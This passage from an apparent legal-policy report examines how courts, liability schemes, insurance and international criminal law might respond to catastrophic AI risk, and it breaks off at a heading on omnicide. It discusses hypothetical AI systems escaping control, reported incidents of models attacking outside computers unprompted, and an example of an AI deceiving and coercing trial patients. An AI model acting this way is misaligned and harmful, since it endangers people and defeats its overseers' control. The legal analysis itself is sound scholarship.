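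In 2009, Johnson named artificially intelligent machines as a possible subject of the next such lawsuit. A claimant would now be in a stronger position than the collider's opponents were. CERN denied that its machine posed any danger, and most physicists agreed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* lists the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, among those who have voiced concern about existential risk from AI. Judges would therefore find it hard to dismiss the warning as the view of a few outsiders.

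The collider's defenders also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth, and dense stars would not have survived if tiny black holes could destroy them. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because nothing like their systems has existed before.

An executive's statement that AI might cause extinction does not explain how it would do so. A claimant before the German court would need to describe the steps from training to disaster and answer the main objections to each. The incidents of July 2026, in which models attacked outside computers without instructions, support one early step. The later steps, in which a system resists every attempt to stop it and kills people on a huge scale, depend more on argument. Argument might be enough for a court that asks whether scientists discuss a possibility and cannot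 exclude it. But the German judges did not need that part of their reasoning to reject the complaint, and a later court could read it narrowly.

A government could also reply that it had considered the risk and found the developers' safeguards adequate. Under the German approach, judges would then ask only whether the assessment was responsible. This reply would be much weaker if the government had made no assessment.

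The American judges pointed out that an order against their government would not stop CERN. A lawsuit over AI could avoid this obstacle, because a government has power over a developer on its own territory. The environmental statute used in Hawaii would still be of little help, because a private company's training run is not normally a federal action.

### The risk that does not materialise

In this case engineers warn in writing that a new AI system may escape, management trains it anyway, and nothing happens. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies, as in *Chongwe v. Zambia* (2000), where police shot and wounded an opposition politician. The shooting was plainly dangerous, but nobody can find out whether the AI system could ever have escaped.

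A court would therefore have to decide whether the state, and not just the company, could reasonably have foreseen the threat when training began. As under the no-harm rule, that would depend on what the government knew and whether it had any system for licensing or supervising such projects.

The Committee also requires an investigation when someone's use of "potentially lethal force" creates a serious risk to life, even if the risk does not materialise. The phrase brings to mind guns and explosives, so it fits an AI training run poorly. But the reason for the rule is to learn from narrow escapes, and that applies equally well to a training run.

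It would be harder to find someone who could sue than to find a legal argument. Potential claimants would not know about the warnings before the training run, because only the company has them, and afterwards they could not show that the run had affected them. A whistleblower could solve the first problem by publishing the warnings in time for someone to seek an urgent order. Without a whistleblower, the Human Rights Committee could still raise the lack of regulation when it next reviewed the country's record, but it could only make recommendations.

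## Liability without fault

Whether a state has breached its duty to prevent harm or protect life depends largely on what its government knew and how carefully it acted. Neither matters under strict liability, which requires anyone who carries on a very dangerous activity to pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from nearby blasting and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. American law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" if they are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully.

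One reason for the rule is fairness, since the operator chose the risk and profits from it while the victim did neither. Another is its effect on behaviour. A company that is liable only for carelessness pays nothing once it meets the expected standard of care, however dangerous the activity remains. If it must pay for all the harm the activity causes, it also has a reason to consider whether to carry on at all. Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of liability for cross-border harm from AI, Tran (2026) argues that this matters especially for AI because the systems are opaque and many companies contribute to them.

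### Liability of states for space objects

The clearest example in international law is the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). It makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays someone else to launch it or provides the territory, so a government cannot escape liability by leaving launches to private companies. The Convention does not cap compensation, which must restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. Liability depends on fault only when the damage occurs in space, such as in a collision between two countries' satellites.

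In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across three provinces and territories, some of it radioactive enough to kill. According to the documents in the Japanese space agency's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, counting only the costs it attributed solely to the satellite, and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

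Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. But the settlement does not mention the Convention or admit liability, so it is weak evidence that strict liability decided the outcome. If the talks had failed, either side could have demanded a claims commission, but its award would have been binding only if both had agreed to be bound.

Canada also argued that strict liability for very risky activities had become a general principle of international law. A lawyer would need the same argument to claim strict liability for AI, since no treaty imposes it. The Soviet Union paid without endorsing the argument, and later state practice does not support it. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) records that states have accepted strict liability for themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities".

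Pemmaraju recounts that the Commission's rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, at first wanted to go further and make states strictly liable for cross-border harm from dangerous activities in general. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s Barbosa had shifted strict liability to the operators, leaving states liable only if they failed to exercise due diligence.

### Liability of nuclear operators

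The treaties on nuclear accidents also make the plant's operator liable and channel all claims to it. Victims need not find out whether the plant's designer, a supplier or a transport company was to blame, and they cannot sue those companies. In return, the treaties limit the amount and duration of the operator's liability. They also require the operator to carry insurance.

Tran reports that under the Paris Convention of 1960 and its later amendments, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant is located and €300 million from the member states together. Claims for property damage generally expire after ten years and claims for injury after thirty. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each state set its own limits.

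The United States has had a similar scheme since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, describes how it works today. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear companies jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. Before the Act, private companies were reluctant to build reactors because no insurer would accept unlimited losses.

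The caps weaken the reasons for strict liability, because victims or taxpayers bear losses above the cap. Germany and Austria contested channelling during the drafting of the Paris Convention because it lets a negligent supplier escape liability to the victims.

### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

The International Law Commission's principles, in *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (Centre for International Law, 2006), offer a general scheme for dangerous activities that have no treaty of their own. Under the fourth principle, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims abroad. Operators should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the industry should maintain a common fund, and if these sources are not enough, the state should make more money available. Foreign victims should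 have access to remedies at least as good as those for local victims.

The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which were already customary law. They have the same scope as its articles on prevention, so they cover activities with a small chance of disaster, but it is just as unclear whether they cover software.

Their definition of an operator is a further problem, because it covers whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs. If an AI system escapes and kills people a month later, the company that ran it could argue that it was no longer in control when they died. A court could avoid this result by treating the escape as the incident, since the company was still running the system until then. An AI treaty would do better to make the developer liable by name.

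### What Tran proposes for AI

Tran draws four elements from these and other schemes, including the international funds that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines regardless of fault. The four elements are strict liability, common compensation funds, channelling, and risk pools shared between countries. She does not combine them into a finished scheme, because she thinks the political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement are too large.

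Governments would still have to define an "AI incident" and decide how much cover to require. High minimums, like those in the Paris Convention, could exclude poorer countries. Public money is also harder to justify than it was for vaccines, because AI companies would keep the profits while taxpayers shared the losses. The United States and China, as rivals, have little reason to trust each other with a common fund.

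Tran finds channelling especially difficult. A nuclear plant has one operator with a lot of capital, but a small company in South-East Asia may build a medical chatbot on a free American model. Channelling claims to the small company would leave victims with little, while channelling them to the model's developer would make it pay for uses it never saw. She doubts there is a workable answer for such supply chains. The problem is smaller for a system that escapes during training, because the developer is then the only company involved.

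### When the defendant cannot pay

If an AI accident killed five million people and the full €1.5 billion from the Paris Convention's three sources went to the bereaved, they would receive €300 per death. The private money in the American nuclear scheme would provide about $2,700 per death. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.

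The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion loses everything in a disaster that costs $100 billion, and it cannot lose more in one that costs a hundred times as much. Strict liability therefore gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. After extinction nobody could claim compensation, so the company's expected liability for that outcome is zero.

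Trout and colleagues suggest ways to raise more money for compensation. AI companies could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear companies have done. Members would have a reason to monitor one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a disaster occurs, and governments could cover losses above a set amount. These measures could help the survivors of a catastrophe, but they do not increase what a company would pay for causing extinction.

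### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that when a company's AI system causes an accident short of catastrophe, courts should make it compensate the victims for their own harm and also pay punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the company risked. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would require neither.

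The formula appears in an online post by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In words, a claimant's punitive damages equal the expected harm that nobody could ever compensate, multiplied by the claimant's share of the harm that can be compensated, and adjusted for how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. In symbols:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

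- S is the punitive damages for this claimant.
- N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, meaning its size multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the claimant's own compensation.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
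- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. Training and using the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

The other figures here are invented. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction costs $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it makes N equal to $80 billion. The company expected to cause $200 million of compensable harm and did so. Half of that harm came from deception, with an elasticity of 0.8, and half from ordinary dosing mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average elasticity is 0.5.

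| Claimant | Own harm (CP) | Share of harm (CP / CT) | Relative elasticity (EP / EA) | Punitive damages (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whom the system deceived | $2 million | 1% | 1.6 | $1.28 billion |
| Patient harmed by a dosing mistake | $2 million | 1% | 0.4 | $320 million |

The claimants together receive $80 billion in punitive damages, which is the expected cost of the extinction risk. The deceived patient receives four times as much as the other because a system that deceives people is closer to one that might escape control. If the company corrected only the dosing mistakes, it would pay less compensation, but the punitive total would stay about the same unless it also reduced N. Since such awards would be a huge windfall for a few patients, Weil suggests putting part of the money into a fund for AI safety.

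### Whether the formula would work

The formula has no effect unless a smaller accident happens first. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the kind of event it could apply to, because a platform in that position could claim the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. But a system capable of causing a catastrophe might do no visible harm beforehand. Weil concedes, in reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might also work hard to eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He proposes giving the elasticity heavy weight to address this, which helps only if some accidents still occur.

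CT is also ambiguous. Weil defines it as expected harm, but adds that a court would mainly have to estimate the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the chance of any small accident was only one in ten. If the court uses actual harm, the company has a one-in-ten chance of paying $80 billion, so its expected payment is only $8 billion for an $80 billion risk. If the court uses expected harm, the company pays the right amount on average, but it owes $800 billion after an accident.

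Someone must also estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil would have experts list the ways the system could cause one, then test how likely it is to be capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. A jury would choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached when the company trained or released the system, without adjusting it for the later accident. The judges in the collider cases avoided this calculation. With the values used above, N is $80 million if the chance of extinction is one in a billion and $800 trillion if it is one in a hundred. Experts' estimates for AI differ by at least that much, so the award could depend on which expert testifies.

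The company must then be able to pay. Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy billions of dollars' worth of AI insurance by 2030, if insurers co-operate. A developer with $20 billion in assets and insurance combined could pay N in full only if the chance of extinction was no more than one in four million. The more dangerous the system, the smaller the share of its true cost the company can pay. Still, a company that might go bankrupt after a modest accident has a much stronger reason to be careful than one that would owe only a few patients' medical bills.

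Existing law is a further obstacle. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law currently requires claimants to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the deceived patient's award is 640 times the compensation. Many European legal systems do not award punitive damages, and the space treaty does not provide for them because it aims only to restore victims to their earlier position.

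Some specialists would change the law in the opposite direction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* favours strict but capped liability, for developers alone, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Insurers can price a capped risk more easily, and they will then inspect the companies they cover. Weil's approach gives the developer a reason to care about harm above the cap, but makes the risk harder to insure. The choice depends partly on which harm matters most. Reliable insurance is probably worth more to victims of a $10 billion accident than a larger claim against a bankrupt company, but a cap removes the only incentive that Weil's formula adds for preventing extinction.

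Other critics accept liability only as a stopgap until governments regulate AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. This argument is good when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but for larger harms it depends on the conditions above.

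### The reckless developer

If the system escapes and kills millions of people, under strict liability the families need to prove only that it caused the deaths. The engineers' warnings would still support punitive damages under the ordinary American rule, because management knowingly took the risk. But the company would run out of money long before it finished compensating the families for the deaths. Weil's formula would have helped only if an earlier accident had given the company a reason to stop.

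A treaty modelled on the space convention would make the home government pay foreign victims even if the company had hidden the warnings from a competent regulator. Under the no-harm rule, that concealment would probably excuse the government. At $1 million for each death, five million deaths would cost $5 trillion, roughly the US government's annual revenue. The space convention also excludes the launching state's own nationals, so American families could not claim against the United States under a treaty copied from it.

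If the treaty instead followed the nuclear model and channelled all claims to the company, it might protect the directors from civil claims, leaving them personally liable only under criminal law.

### The risk that does not materialise

If the same company ignores the same warnings and no harm results, nobody has a claim, because strict liability still requires proof of harm even though it doesn't require proof of fault. Weil's formula also gives zero, however large the risk was, because there is no injured claimant.

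Compulsory insurance could still affect the decision to train. In a talk described on the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* page, Weil outlines insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer could ask to see the engineers' warnings before covering the training run. If every insurer refused, the company could not lawfully train the model, so the requirement would work much like a licence.

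However, insurers would not price the whole danger, because they never pay more than the policy's limit. Suppose the limit is $1 billion and the system has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. The insurer's expected loss is at most $1 million, a premium the company could easily afford. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm to everyone else is $80 trillion.

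## Crimes against humanity

A company that has killed millions of people could not compensate all their families, but a court could still send its directors to prison. Crimes against humanity date as a legal category from the charters of the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals, which tried German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War. The crime consists of taking part in an organised attack on civilians, which is narrower than the offence against the whole human species that its name suggests. Directors who took a gamble that went wrong would not be guilty of it, however many people died, because they had not taken part in an attack.

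The most widely used definition of crimes against humanity comes from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Court has jurisdiction over only four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

### The elements of the crime

Article 7 of the Rome Statute, as amended (International Criminal Court, 2021), defines crimes against humanity. The Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), which helps judges interpret the Statute, breaks the definition down further. A prosecutor has to prove four things.

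1. The accused committed a listed act. Article 7 has eleven entries, including murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. The last covers "other inhumane acts" of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.
2. The act was part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. An attack is a course of conduct in which people commit listed acts many times. It need not be military.
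3. A state or an organisation had a policy of committing the attack. It must "actively promote or encourage" the attack, so tolerating crime through incompetence is not normally enough.
4. The accused knew that the act was part of the attack, or meant it to be. Nobody needs to know every detail of the plan.

A police officer who kills one dissident as part of a government campaign to murder dissidents meets all four conditions. A serial killer does not, despite committing many murders, because the murders do not carry out any organisation's policy.

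Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires a policy. *Crimes against Humanity*, a Leiden University study of Article 7 and custom, contrasts two views. Judge Loucaides of the European Court of Human Rights thought the Statute could be read as stating the existing international definition, while the scholar Antonio Cassese thought the policy requirement went beyond custom. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed with Cassese in 2002. A national court that applied custom could therefore convict someone whom the ICC would have to acquit.

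The ICC's judges have little room to adapt the definition to new technology. Article 22 forbids them to extend a crime's definition by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 sets "intent and knowledge" as the default mental requirement for all the Court's crimes. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

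In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, judges considered whether the second half of that definition could cover recklessness. The International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) distinguishes three states of mind, which examples involving an aircraft can illustrate. In the first, a bomber wants the passengers dead. In the second, a bomber wants only the insurance money for the cargo but knows that the passengers will almost inevitably die. In the third, someone sends up an aircraft he knows to be faulty, accepting that it may crash. Lawyers call this third state of mind *dolus eventualis*, and it is roughly the same as recklessness.

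The judges held that Article 30 covers the two bombers but not the third person. They reasoned that the drafters wrote "will occur" when they could have written "may occur". The accused must see the consequence as a "virtual certainty", meaning that only something unforeseen could prevent it.

In 2007, other judges of the Court had taken the opposite view in the case of the militia leader Thomas Lubanga. They accepted that a person acts with intent if he is aware of a risk and reconciles himself to the outcome (quoted in teaching materials from CILRAP, a research centre on international law). The Court's appeal judges settled the matter in the same case in December 2014 by adopting virtual certainty as the standard.

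Other international courts have been less strict. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. In its 2003 *Stakić* judgment, the tribunal wrote that killing with "manifest indifference" to human life could count as intentional even if the risk was minimal. Excluding recklessness was therefore a choice states made in the Rome Statute, and they could choose differently in another treaty.

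### Genocide

Genocide has a more demanding mental element. Under Article 6, the accused must intend to destroy, in whole or in part, "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group ...". The words "as such" mean the killer chooses the victims because they belong to the group.

In other ways genocide is easier to prove than a crime against humanity, because it does not require a policy or an organisation. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, the killing must either form part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct or be capable of destroying the group by itself. One person who released a pathogen designed to kill a single ethnic group could meet that condition.

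Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and humanity as a whole is not such a group. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who means to kill everybody also means to destroy every group. The defence would answer that the attacker chose the victims as human beings, not as members of a particular group, and ambiguity in the definition of a crime is resolved in favour of the accused. A plan to kill all eight billion people alive would therefore probably not be genocide, although a plan to kill all six million Danes would be. Crimes against humanity cover more victims because Article 7 of the Rome Statute protects "any" civilian population, whatever its members have in common.

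### The deliberate attack

Suppose a private group that wants to kill as many people as possible uses an AI system to make a pathogen, then releases it and kills millions. The killings fit the listed acts of murder and extermination, and the members' intent is clear. The other elements of crimes against humanity are harder to establish.

The group must count as an organisation. In 2010, when the Court authorised an investigation into the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, two of the three judges held that a group qualified if it was capable of acts that infringe basic human values. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, dissented because he thought an organisation had to resemble a state in some respects. Trial judges took a broad view again in 2014, asking mainly whether a group was organised well enough to co-ordinate the attack.

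On the broad view, a dozen people with a working pathogen would probably qualify as an organisation. Until now, the capability to kill on this scale has usually required many members, a hierarchy and a lot of money, so the two approaches would often have led to the same result. AI could make their results differ by giving a very small group the capability of a much larger one. But neither approach covers someone who acts alone, because an individual's plan is not the policy of an organisation. A lone attacker with the same pathogen and the same number of victims would therefore fall outside Article 7.

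Everyone alive can probably count as a civilian population. A population is still civilian even if some soldiers live among it, and soldiers make up less than 1% of the world's people. The attackers can belong to the population they want to destroy, since governments that murder their own citizens commit crimes against humanity.

The defence might also argue that one release of a pathogen is a single act, not a "course of conduct" involving many acts. A prosecutor could reply that each death is a separate murder and that making, transporting and releasing the pathogen formed a course of conduct. This reply seems strong enough for an attack at several sites, but weaker for a single vial opened in one airport.

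If the police arrest the members before the release, the charge is attempt. Article 25 requires "a substantial step" that begins the execution of the crime. Taking the finished pathogen to an airport would surely qualify, but asking an AI system for instructions probably would not. The Statute has no general offence of conspiracy, so it does not make an agreement to kill everyone a crime by itself. Anyone who completely and voluntarily gives up the plan escapes punishment for the attempt.

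Under Article 7, an attempt to kill all of humanity is the same crime as an attempt to kill the population of a city. The Court can impose life imprisonment for either. The loss of all future generations is at most a reason for a heavier sentence. Proposed crimes such as omnicide are meant to fill this gap.

A national court would probably try the group for murder or terrorism, and prosecutors there would not have to prove a policy or an organisation. The ICC may take a case only when no state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it. One ground for stepping in is the "total or substantial collapse" of a country's courts, which a pandemic of this kind might well cause. The ICC would therefore be useful mainly as a backup, if it was still working and somebody could deliver the suspects to The Hague.

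### The reckless developer

In one scenario, a company's management reads written warnings that a new AI system may escape control but trains it anyway, and millions of people die. The death toll is large enough for a widespread attack, but there was no attack, because the company was trying to build a product and directed nothing against civilians.

A prosecutor would have difficulty describing the killings by the escaped system as the attack, because an attack consists of listed acts such as murder, and the Statute's definitions assume that a human being commits them. The crime also requires the company to have had a policy of attacking civilians. Its policy was to train the system, and doing something dangerous is different from promoting or encouraging the harm that results.

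The directors also lacked the necessary intent. They knew that the system *might* escape, while Article 30 requires awareness that the deaths *will* occur. The judges have not set a percentage for virtual certainty, but an engineer's estimate of 10%, or even 50%, would fall well short. If the engineers had written that mass deaths were practically certain, the directors would have had the required state of mind, but the prosecution would still have to prove an attack and a policy.

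Article 28 comes close to fitting the facts. It makes a civilian superior responsible if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so, and he failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. The directors did disregard warnings, but the warnings were about an AI system. Coco doubts that such a system can be a subordinate, because controlling a weapon or an algorithm differs from having authority over people. Article 28 also requires the subordinates to have committed a crime, which the engineers had not done and the system cannot do.

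Some scholars would lower the mental requirement for crimes involving AI. Coco discusses negligence as a possible standard, as well as Christine Carpenter's proposal of strict liability for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Such changes might help convict a general who deploys an unreliable autonomous weapon in a war, where there is clearly an armed attack. They would not make the developer guilty of a crime against humanity, because the required attack and policy would still be missing.

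The directors could still face charges under national law. Many countries punish reckless or grossly negligent killing as manslaughter, and *Stakić* mentions that American law can treat large-scale reckless killing as murder. The company's home country could bring such charges without a new treaty, if it wanted to.

### When developers are accomplices

A developer can be guilty of helping someone else carry out an attack. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, this help can include "providing the means" for the crime. The case law of other tribunals requires the help to have a substantial effect on the crime, but it may be given long beforehand and from far away. A company's engineers could therefore be accomplices to an attack that takes place on another continent.

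The main difficulty is again the state of mind. At the ICC an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier who wants only to be paid does not have that purpose, even if he knows what the customer will do. Customary law is less demanding, because several tribunals have accepted that knowing one is assisting a crime is enough.

Coco's example is an intelligence officer who oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows the system is biased and open to misuse but justifies it on national security grounds. The government later uses the flagged data to round up members of a targeted group. The officer did not act in order to help persecute anyone, so liability depends on whether the court requires purpose or accepts knowledge.

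The ICC can also hold a person liable for contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the contributor need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco thinks this could cover a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client despite knowing of the client's criminal plans.

Several variations on the deliberate attack show where this puts the limit for developers.

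- The group uses an ordinary subscription and nobody at the company notices. No one is an accomplice.
- The company publishes a model for anyone to download, after its own tests show that it could help to make a pathogen. The managers foresee that some unknown person may misuse it, but they do not know that this group intends to. They are probably not accomplices, although a national court might find them reckless.
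- An employee reviews the group's conversations, understands the plan and renews its access because it pays well. He lacks the purpose of helping, but his knowledge of the group's intention could make him guilty through the second route.
- An engineer who shares the group's aims removes the model's safeguards for it. She acts for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so either route is available.

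Reviewing suspicious conversations may therefore give a company's staff the knowledge that makes them criminally liable if they do nothing, so they are safer from this charge if the company never looks. Legislators could correct this incentive by requiring companies to monitor and report, which the Rome Statute does not do.

Developers may also be guilty of instigation, which means prompting others to commit a crime. Coco imagines an engineer at a state agency who designs a social media algorithm to spread posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority, knowing that this will escalate persecution. The posts must influence the people who attack the minority, so the engineer is not guilty of instigation if those people had already decided to attack.

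All these forms of complicity require another person to commit a crime, or at least attempt one. If the judges decided that the group was too small to be an organisation, its members would not have committed a crime against humanity, so the engineer could not be an accomplice to one. Nobody can be an accomplice to an AI system that kills people on its own initiative, either. Coco would treat a person who deliberately uses such a system to kill as the direct perpetrator, as if he had pulled a trigger. But if no human intended the deaths, there may be nobody to convict under existing law, a situation some scholars call a "hard AI crime".

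### Whom the Court cannot try

Article 25 limits the ICC's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the Court can try a company's chief executive but cannot fine or dissolve the company. During the 1998 negotiations, France proposed letting the Court try companies too. Delegates dropped the idea, partly because many countries did not then allow criminal charges against companies, so their own courts could not have taken such cases first.

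The same words exclude AI systems. Amending them would not be enough, because crimes require intent or knowledge, and Coco argues that AI as usually conceived has neither in the relevant sense. Punishment would also serve little purpose if the system could not feel guilt or suffer from a sentence. A minority of scholars thinks that sufficiently autonomous systems may one day bear criminal responsibility. Most say responsibility should stay with the developers, commanders and users, as a UN expert group also advised for autonomous weapons.

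The Court also lacks jurisdiction over many of the relevant people. It can act only if the conduct took place in a country that accepts its jurisdiction, the accused is a national of such a country, or the UN Security Council refers the situation to the prosecutor. The United States and China have not joined the Court, and both can veto a referral.

The International Criminal Court may be able to try people from non-member states if their victims die in a member state. In 2018 its judges accepted jurisdiction over the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, because part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, a member. By the same reasoning, the Court might try an American who knowingly helped a group release a pathogen in France. It would still depend on some government to arrest him.

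### Why the Court has no endangerment offence

Nobody can be guilty under the Rome Statute merely for exposing the world to a serious risk. A charge of attempt would not cover this conduct either, because it requires the accused to intend the crime, and a director who hopes that an AI system will stay under control does not intend to kill anyone.

The omission follows from the Court's purpose. The states that created the Court limited it to "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community", and the preamble refers to millions of victims of atrocities during the twentieth century. Those states left dangerous work that harmed nobody to national regulators.

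A few war crimes come close to endangerment. One is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian losses clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the wording refers to the launch, not to actual deaths. Another covers medical or scientific experiments that "cause death to or seriously endanger the health" of people in an enemy's power. So states have been willing to punish people, including scientists, for creating danger. But these offences apply only in armed conflict, and the rule on experiments protects people such as prisoners. Someone on the other side of the world from a training run is not in the developer's power in that sense, and Article 22 prevents judges from extending the offence by analogy.

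### The planned convention

Crimes against humanity have no treaty of their own, unlike genocide and war crimes. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided in resolution 79/122 to negotiate one. A conference to negotiate it is due to meet for three weeks in 2028 and three weeks in 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page, and Human Rights Watch expects that states could adopt a convention as soon as 2029. The convention would require states that joined to make the crimes punishable under their own law and to prosecute or extradite suspects, but it would not create a new court.

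The negotiators start from draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2019. According to the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), these articles use the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity with three changes. ABILA also says the Commission never considered the merits of the additional crimes that governments and campaigners had proposed.

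The preparatory committee for a treaty on crimes against humanity held its first session in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* describes a slow start, in which Russia challenged the election of the chair within five minutes. Some states wanted to add environmental harm, starvation, forced marriage and gender apartheid to the listed acts, and to make conspiracy and incitement punishable. Others, including Germany and Liechtenstein, seemed reluctant to add any crimes.

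Governments then had until 30 April to submit written amendments. *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026) counts 64 documents from 62 states and entities. Almost every amendment to the definition would add a prohibited act, such as forced marriage, the slave trade, gender apartheid or starvation. Germany, despite its earlier reluctance, supported adding forced marriage and the slave trade. Switzerland's *Proposals for Amendments to the Draft Articles on Prevention and Punishment* is more cautious and asks that the convention stay "firmly anchored" in existing law.

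The definition may therefore become wider, but it would still not cover the reckless developer. The additions Raman describes are new kinds of abuse, and each would still have to be part of an attack on civilians carried out under a policy. None concerns AI or would make recklessness sufficient. A conspiracy offence would be more useful against the deliberate attack, because prosecutors could charge members of a group once they had agreed on a plan, before anyone took a substantial step towards carrying it out.

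Two features of the draft articles matter more for AI companies than the amendments to the definition. States would have to make companies liable as well as individuals, where appropriate and subject to their own law. The draft also lists aiding and abetting without requiring that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so national courts could treat knowledge as sufficient. A supplier that knowingly equipped an attacker might then face a charge that the ICC could not bring.

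States would have to prevent crimes against humanity as well as punish them. *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (Pezzano, 2026) reports that Colombia and Brazil want to write a due diligence standard into this duty, while Japan would delete the paragraph containing the general obligation because it considers later articles sufficient. Under such a standard, a government that let companies sell pathogen-design tools without any checks might have to explain what it had done to keep them from attackers. But the duty would cover only crimes within the definition, so it would not require a state to stop a training run that was merely reckless.

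Enforcement is less certain than the definition. Raman found only two detailed designs for a monitoring body, one from Portugal and one from the Nordic countries, although Pezzano lists several other governments that support the idea. Nine states led by Belgium propose making the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice compulsory for disputes under the convention, and Israel objects that this would undermine the principle of consent. Raman expects most of the new acts to stay in the text that goes to the conference, and thinks any monitoring body will probably come later, in an optional protocol. The preparatory committee meets again from 12 to 15 April 2027.

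## Proposed crimes of endangering or destroying humanity

International criminal law has two gaps concerning threats to all of humanity. It treats an attempt to kill everyone on Earth as the same crime as an attempt to kill the population of a city, and it does not criminalize knowingly risking everyone's death. Scholars have proposed a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, to fill the first gap. In 2017, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime of postericide to fill the second. It would punish conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction, even if no harm followed. Proposals for crimes of ecocide and mass destruction concern smaller disasters, but they show how a new crime might enter international law.

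| Proposed crime | Conduct | Fault | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intention | Extinction, for the completed crime |
| Postericide | Systematic conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Intention or recklessness | None |
| Ecocide (2021 draft) | Unlawful or wanton acts that endanger the environment | Knowledge that severe damage is substantially likely | None |
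| Mass destruction | Destroying civilians and civilian objects in war without military necessity | Intention to carry out the destruction | Large-scale destruction |

### Omnicide

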